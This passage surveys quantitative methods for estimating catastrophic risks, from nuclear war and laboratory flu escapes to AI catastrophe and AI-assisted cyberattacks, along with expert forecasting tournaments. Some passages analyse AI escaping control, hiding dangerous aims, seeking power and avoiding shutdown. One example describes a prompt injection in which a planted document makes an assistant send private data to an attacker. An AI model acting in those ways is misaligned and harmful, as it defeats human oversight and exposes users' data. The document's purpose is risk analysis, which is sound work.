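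Repeated near misses can also make people complacent, as the eroded O-rings did at NASA before Challenger's last flight. Counts of near misses also depend on what gets reported. Governments keep many nuclear incidents secret, and an organisation that encourages staff to report mistakes may appear more dangerous than one that punishes them for doing so. A rise in reported near misses could therefore mean that the danger is growing or that people have become better at noticing it.

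## Modelling chains of causes for events that have never happened

To turn a near miss into a probability, analysts have to estimate how likely the remaining steps towards disaster were. They can divide the event into steps, use precedents for the steps that have them, and ask experts about the rest.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, illustrates the idea with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures pierced a fuel tank. For the last two steps, engineers could have used data on fuel leaks and fires in other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis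 might well have grounded Concorde before the crash. But he already knew which chain to examine, while an analyst in 1999 would have had to weigh the tyres against other hazards, such as engine faults and rudders that had lost pieces in flight.

### From a chain of steps to a Bayesian network

If a disaster requires steps A, B and C, its probability is:

*P*(A, B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B)

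The probability of a whole chain of events is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. This rule holds whether or not the steps are related. Errors arise when analysts estimate each step on its own and multiply the results as if the steps were independent.

Suppose a criminal group must break into a company's network, take over its main servers and disable its backups. Experts give each step a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. Now suppose that half of all such groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed only 10% of the time. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of completing all three is:

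0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365

The true risk is therefore almost three times the first estimate. The product formula gives the same answer if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. A group that has broken in is probably skilled, so it has an 82% chance of succeeding at the second step, and a group that has completed both steps has an 89% chance at the third. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 0.365.

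A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. The analyst draws a variable for the group's skill, with an arrow to each of the three steps, and gives every variable a table of its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes. Any fault tree can be converted to a Bayesian network. An AND gate becomes a variable whose table contains a 1 where all its causes occur and a 0 everywhere else. The analyst can then replace the ones and zeros with other probabilities, or add a cause that several branches share. The analyst can also update the network with new evidence. If defenders detect a break-in, the probability that the group is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and the estimates for the later steps rise with it.

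However, the tables grow quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. The arrows also cannot form a loop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard network therefore cannot directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to one another.

### Nuclear war

In 2008 Hellman used a chain of four steps to estimate the chance that nuclear deterrence would fail. For simplicity, he considered only crises over Cuba. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) lists the steps, and a news article, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), reports how he estimated the first three.

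| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurs that could start a crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 33% | One of the three did |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement, based on the crisis of 1962 |
| A full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Judgement |

Multiplying these gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or one full-scale war every 200 to 5,000 years. Hellman compares this to living among at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. He considers the estimate a lower bound because it omits every cause of war except a crisis over Cuba, but this holds only if the inputs are not too high.

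The inputs are based on little data. The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, and one case in three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Neither knew that the Soviet submarines that American destroyers were harassing carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. These facts are good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but they do not determine the right figure.

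Hellman's later *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) still recommends risk analysis for finding ways to make war less likely, but estimates the probability with a simpler argument. At 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. At 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war, which Hellman finds too optimistic. That leaves roughly 1% a year, or a range of 0.3% to 3%. The 60 years without a nuclear war are evidence for the upper limit, but the lower limit is a matter of judgement, because such a period would be no surprise at 0.1% or any lower rate.

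A constant yearly rate also hides large changes in risk over time. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, those would be about 1% and 17% a year.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a more specific chain, in which a warning system in the United States or Russia gives a false alarm, the country's leaders believe it, and they launch missiles in what they take to be retaliation. The model combines fault trees with Poisson processes, which describe events that occur at random at some average rate. Its inputs include the rate of false alarms, the probability of a crisis, which Barrett and colleagues took from Hellman,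 and the probability that leaders would respond to an alarm by launching.

To illustrate such a model with invented figures, suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, the two countries are in crisis 2% of the time, and leaders would launch after one in ten alarms during a crisis. The risk from alarms during crises is then 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.02% a year. But crises may cause alarms, because both sides move forces and watch each other more closely. If alarms are ten times as frequent during a crisis, the risk is 0.2% a year. Data to settle such questions are scarce. In an online supplement, Barrett and colleagues note that little public information exists on how often warnings have led officers to confer about a possible attack.

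Other models cover more routes to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 interrelated scenarios and compares them with 60 historical incidents. Researchers at RAND drew simple fault trees for three ways a misunderstanding could lead to a nuclear strike. They found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing this risk. Congress asked the National Academies to study the available methods, and Hellman wrote his 2020 comments for that study. The resulting report did not adopt a figure for the probability of nuclear war. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, argues that a fuller list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on past risks, but that case studies cannot provide precise estimates.

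### A laboratory escape of influenza

A short chain can produce as much disagreement as a long one. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of such work with a two-step model:

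*P*(pandemic) = *P*(a worker catches the virus) × *P*(it spreads widely, given that)

For the first step, they used records from American high-containment laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. For the second, they used simulations of influenza outbreaks, which gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did the work. Allowing for how many people might catch the virus and how many of those might die, they calculated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

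Fouchier replied in 2015 using the same model and concluded that his research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate was over 30 million times higher.

The whole gap comes from the two inputs. Fouchier argued that average records were of little use for estimating the risk at his own laboratory. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, and his building had stronger containment than most. His staff were vaccinated, which made infection less likely, and antiviral drugs and quarantine would make an infected worker less likely to pass the virus on. He therefore reduced both probabilities.

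These are sensible reasons to expect a lower risk, but they do not support a reduction that large. Even if all 2,000 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the absence of any viral infections would only put the 95% upper limit at about 0.15% a year, hardly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. The rest of the reduction depends on how well the precautions work and whether they fail independently. Seven independent precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it ten-million-fold. But if one mistake in 10,000 defeats all seven, the reduction cannot exceed 10,000-fold. One such mistake is not knowing which virus is in the tube. In 2014 an American government laboratory found that it had sent out samples of a milder bird flu contaminated with H5N1.

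Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. Records from ordinary high-containment laboratories may overstate the risk at a better one, and the top of their range for the second step is 12 times the bottom. But their estimate is much closer to the available data than Fouchier's. Justifying his would require showing that no common failure defeats the precautions even once in many thousands of accidents, and no laboratory has enough experience to show that.

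### Catastrophes caused by advanced AI

Laboratory infections have happened before, but almost every step by which an AI might escape human control and cause a global catastrophe is unprecedented. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who had also worked on the model of inadvertent war, drew a fault tree for catastrophes caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. In their tree, somebody builds an AI that can repeatedly improve its own design, and nobody restrains it before it becomes powerful enough to overrule humanity. It then pursues aims that are dangerous to people, and nothing deters it.

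AND gates connect these conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent the accident. The tree is therefore useful for finding places to intervene, such as control over who builds the system or research into giving it safe aims. But the conditions are probably not independent. An AI capable enough to escape its restraints might also be better at hiding dangerous aims, which would make two safeguards fail for the same reason. The tree also covers only one kind of catastrophe, leaving out others such as people using a less capable AI to make a biological weapon.

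In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise in a similar chain would come true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
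| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader can also update the chain one step at a time. For example, someone who now regards the first premise as certain and accepts the other figures would estimate the risk at about 8%.

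Few of the figures come from data, and informed people disagree widely about them. The researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Laying out the premises let the reviewers see which ones they disagreed about, but did not lead them to agree.

Other researchers avoid exact figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the "PRA for AI" framework, in which assessors place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood and at one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. To find scenarios, assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature alone reached the highest plausible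 level.

Assessors then trace each scenario forwards from the AI system and backwards from the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can add a Bayesian network for groups of related scenarios.

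Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over depth in the framework, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. When assessors disagree, they discuss their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimates. This partly makes up for routes they overlooked, but it also makes the results deliberately cautious rather than best guesses. When the framework came out, its assessment tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing, so there was no record of how well its ratings matched events.

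### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method that uses explicit probabilities. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into measurable factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each capability level would change the factors, and combine the answers.

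Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Expected annual damage in each scenario is the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $2 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 30, attempts per group to 12, the success rate to 6% and the damage per success to $250,000, the expected damage rises to $5.4 million a year. This is 2.7 times the original figure, although no single factor rose by more than half.

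The probability of success depends on a chain of tactics, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. Analysts multiply the conditional probabilities of the tactics when attackers need all of them. When any one of several techniques would be enough, analysts calculate the probability that at least one works. If two independent techniques have 30% and 40% chances of working, that probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%.

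Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, ranked from easy to hard, to define levels of AI capability. They asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI able to do every task up to a given one, and to estimate each factor in that case. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

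A computer then fits a curve to each answer. Probabilities get a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. Other quantities get a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is:

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

For estimates of at least 10 attackers, most likely 20 and at most 90, the mean is 30. The computer then combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values, as in a reactor PRA. Each round uses the curves of one randomly chosen expert, which preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic or optimistic about everything.

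In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do all the tasks. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help either amateurs or experts more.

Human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part, each making about 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts. For ransomware, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes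 more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction was statistical, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had. If the range for the number of attackers narrows from 10–90 to 15–25 while the best guess stays at 20, the PERT mean drops from 30 to 20, and expected damage falls by a third.

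Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. In one small check of the process, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch obvious errors, but it is not evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

### Why the products can mislead

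Twenty-two experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance met in 2026 to discuss how to model AI risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the experts did not agree on which type of model suits which risk, how often to update a model, or what standard of validation would be good enough.

Dependence was among the problems they left open. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled criminals, ignoring dependence made a three-step attack look about a third as likely as it was. For a ten-step attack, the estimate would be 0.1% instead of 17%. Assuming independence can also make the chance of success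 look too high when attackers have several alternative routes, because a shared obstacle may block them all.

Critics also argue that splitting an event into many stages can make it seem too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles to Donald Trump winning the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance of clearing each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won. One surprise does not prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who clears the first few hurdles has shown strengths that will help with the rest, so the later figures should have been higher. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His colleague Nate Soares, whose estimate was above 77%, made a similar criticism of Carlsmith's report.

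The arithmetic is correct, so the criticism applies to how people choose the inputs. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 50% give less than 2%, so a habit of choosing moderate figures will make any long chain look unlikely. Psychologists have also found an opposite bias, in which people tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will occur, so a low product may correct a first estimate that was too high. One way to check the result is to list the ways the catastrophe might be avoided and estimate their combined probability. If the probabilities of catastrophe and avoidance do not add up to about 100%, at least one of them is wrong.

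Omitted routes are harder to check. A Bayesian network can include a "leak", the probability that the accident happens through a route nobody modelled. If the known routes carry a 1% risk and the leak is 5%, the total is about 6%, and most of it comes from the part analysts understand least. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not included every route. Workshop participants suggested that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk.

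Adding detail to a model can make omissions worse. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers would get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed. If analysts ask only about phishing and software flaws, the calculation leaves out bribing an employee. Detail also makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose each of ten inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of up to about nine. If every input is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of 1,024.

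Nobody can check these models against past catastrophes, but researchers can test parts of them. They can run randomised trials in which some novices have an AI's help with a hacking task and others do not, then compare the difference in results with the experts' estimates for that step. Analysts can also keep a list of their assumptions and revise the model when one fails, for instance because a much more capable AI has come out. Neither check covers the link from a successful attack to a worldwide catastrophe, which researchers cannot test in trials.

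### Disagreements and bottlenecks

People who build these models often value what they learn from building them more than the final estimate. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier could have argued indefinitely about whether the research was "safe". With a shared model, they narrowed the dispute to whether a laboratory's precautions fail independently and how often an infected worker would start an outbreak. Investigators can collect evidence on both, starting with records of accidents and breaches of procedure.

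A model can also show where a safeguard would help most. In a single chain, halving the probability of any step halves the probability of the disaster, so the best target is the step that is cheapest to make less likely. When several routes lead to the disaster, a step they share is usually a better target, such as the presence of water in the corroding pipeline.

As with reactors, such comparisons may hold even when errors make the total unreliable. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour building several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share. They also vary the standard of evidence with the decision. A rough estimate may be enough to choose between two safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs a credible upper bound on the risk, which models that omit routes cannot provide.

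Even a ranking can be wrong if every model omits the same factor. In Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model, accidental nuclear war became less likely if leaders could more easily tell a submarine attack from a false alarm, or if nuclear forces spent part of the time on lower alert. But GCRI (2020) advises further analysis before anyone adopts either measure, because the model does not include deliberate attacks. An enemy might be more tempted to strike first against forces on lower alert.

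## Expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

Models of nuclear war and AI catastrophe have gaps that no historical record can fill, so analysts usually ask experts for estimates. The answers can depend on the wording of the question, who else is present, and how accustomed the experts are to thinking in probabilities. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for limiting these influences.

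### From separate opinions to one estimate

In most procedures, organisers first train experts to express uncertainty in numbers and let them practise on questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a single hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves forecasts. Each expert then makes an estimate alone, so that nobody follows the most senior or talkative member of the panel. Next, the experts compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the results.

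The way organisers present a question can matter as much as these steps. The researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, and they disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why no disease could do the same, and had the specialists work out what properties such a disease would need. They then gave usable estimates that agreed reasonably well. One still called the event impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop it. The method got experts to engage with a question they had dismissed, although an interviewer who argues that something is possible may also push the estimates up.

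The way organisers combine experts' answers can change the result. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The average is 6.7%, nearly all of it due to the fifth expert, while the median is 1%. The median would still be 1% if the fifth expert had said 3%. Using it therefore limits the effect of a careless answer, but also of a warning from someone who may know more than the rest.

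Medians can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 80% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 20% and 30%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 16% risk of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 0.9%, 16% and 3%, with a median of 3%. An analyst who elicits each step separately can therefore get a total that most of the panel would reject.

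The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire, and a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to justify it. The experts then answer again, for two or more rounds, and ideally converge. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague, but some people may still move towards the group to avoid spoiling the agreement.

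In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants defend their estimates to one another directly, then submit final figures anonymously for the organisers to aggregate. The protocol does not aim for consensus, and it keeps real differences of opinion visible, which is useful when the evidence is thin. However, open discussion sometimes polarises participants.

### Weighting experts by their record

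Both procedures usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or can easily find out. Suppose each expert answers 20 of these questions by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only ten times is overconfident and gets little weight. Several studies have found that Cooke's weighting predicts better than a simple average.

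For a volcano or a dam, organisers can ask calibration questions about similar volcanoes or dams. Questions about human extinction have no known answers, so organisers would have to ask about something else, such as AI test scores a year ahead. Predicting those scores requires judging how fast AI is advancing. Predicting extinction also requires judging how governments and companies would respond over decades, and an expert could be good at the first kind of prediction but poor at the second. Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to find out how the two skills are related.

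They are also sceptical of the substitutes. Ratings by colleagues may mean little in a field where nobody has a relevant record. Another is to ask experts the same question twice, some time apart, and favour those whose answers are stable. But an expert may change an answer because of new evidence, as a good forecaster should.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project measured the track records of more than 2,000 people in forecasting world events. Participants gave probabilities, which the project scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and a perfect score is 0. Some participants, whom the project called superforecasters, did consistently well on all kinds of questions and outperformed specialists and professional intelligence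 analysts. However, their accuracy fell considerably on questions more than 12 months ahead.

Prediction markets also reward accuracy, because traders profit when they are right, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Markets on possible precursors, such as a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon, would avoid this problem, though someone would still have to estimate how likely the precursor is to lead to extinction.

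### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helps to run, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast the dangers facing humanity. Williams, in a post written with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organisers, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them, and they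 wrote over five million words in all.

The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, a technique called reciprocal scoring. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of every risk. This is some reason to favour the lower estimates, but predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from judging the risks themselves.

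In the tournament, a catastrophe was an event that killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
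| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about natural extinction, the risk for which they had the most data. Their estimate is equivalent to about one in 2 million a year, well within the limits that researchers have derived from humanity's long survival. Their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight, so the experts were not uniformly more pessimistic. The true risk may not lie between the two groups' figures. Karger stresses that both groups may be wrong, because there is hardly any research on how well people forecast very unlikely events.

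A survey of the public suggests that the errors could be very large. When the organisers asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, the typical answer was about a million times lower. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker for experts, who had mostly considered the subject before, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the ratio were a thousand times smaller, the choice of format would still change an estimate a thousandfold.

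The choice of participants also matters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger mentions possible biases in the other direction, since the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares the results with a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the crowd put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30% that summer, more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

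### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped months of argument would bring the groups closer, but neither changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, which is easier to do when their forecasts will not be tested soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

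Participants offered more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the debate was spread over 59 questions instead of focusing on the few that divided people. He met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress was hype. Another participant doubted that written comment threads could settle such complicated disagreements and wanted to arrange calls.

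In a follow-up study, FRI tested whether more time would help the two sides converge. About 11 people on each side spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the groups largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged.

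They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but they gave this only about a 1% chance.

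Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Besides extinction, very bad outcomes included the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Even so, people who nearly agree about the next millennium might support much of the same safety research but disagree about how urgent it is.

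### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

Neither beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. In any quiet period, the rules would also have done well on most questions about disasters until a disaster occurred. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

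The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
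|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same advances in AI, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the pace of AI, but it is little evidence about whether fast progress ends in catastrophe.

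FRI also used the scores to test the assumption behind weighting forecasters by track record. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of any long-term risk, so giving the best short-term forecasters more weight would hardly change the overall estimates.

More questions will resolve in 2030, and one may separate the groups more clearly. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. When FRI published the scores, it was also preparing to survey a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation this way since the 1960s, which lets them see when opinion changed and compare it with events.

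### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard the tournament as the best exercise of its kind but reject its figures as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability alone does not justify it. A forecaster could support an estimate with past cases, a theory, or a record of accurate forecasts, but they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

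In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that no past case closely resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. titotal adds that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low risk, but it would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about. titotal accepts that theory can support a risk estimate for asteroids. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and do not address whether people would lose control.

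A good track record is little evidence that a forecaster can judge the probability of very rare events, because errors about such events barely change the forecaster's score. Suppose a disaster has a one in a million chance and a forecaster says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If the disaster doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.0001. Giving 60% instead of 70% to an election result that comes true adds 0.07 to the penalty, or 700 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show from their Brier scores that the other is better.

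Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also encourage caution. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to an event that happens, so it is safer to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

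If governments must use someone's forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer those of superforecasters, because earlier research found that specialists forecast less well. The scores published a year later make that preference harder to defend for AI. Their larger argument still holds, because neither group has shown that it can distinguish a 3% risk of extinction from a 0.003% risk.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, which allows probabilities for one-off events. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that such events can have probabilities. They object that p(doom) estimates have too little support to justify costly laws.

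A more damaging reply came from a reader, Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. A government that adopts only policies justified at negligible risk rules out those that would be justified only if the risk were as high as 3%. It is then acting as though the 3% estimate were wrong, even if it never states an estimate of its own.

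Karger argues that officials who hold hearings on a risk, or decline to, already rely on a forecast, usually an unstated one, and that others can't challenge it until someone makes it explicit. But stating a number doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of AI catastrophe as evidence of optimism, which baffled many experts. Karger also accepts that officials are right to want more than a number. American intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts, partly because decision-makers wanted to examine the reasoning behind them.

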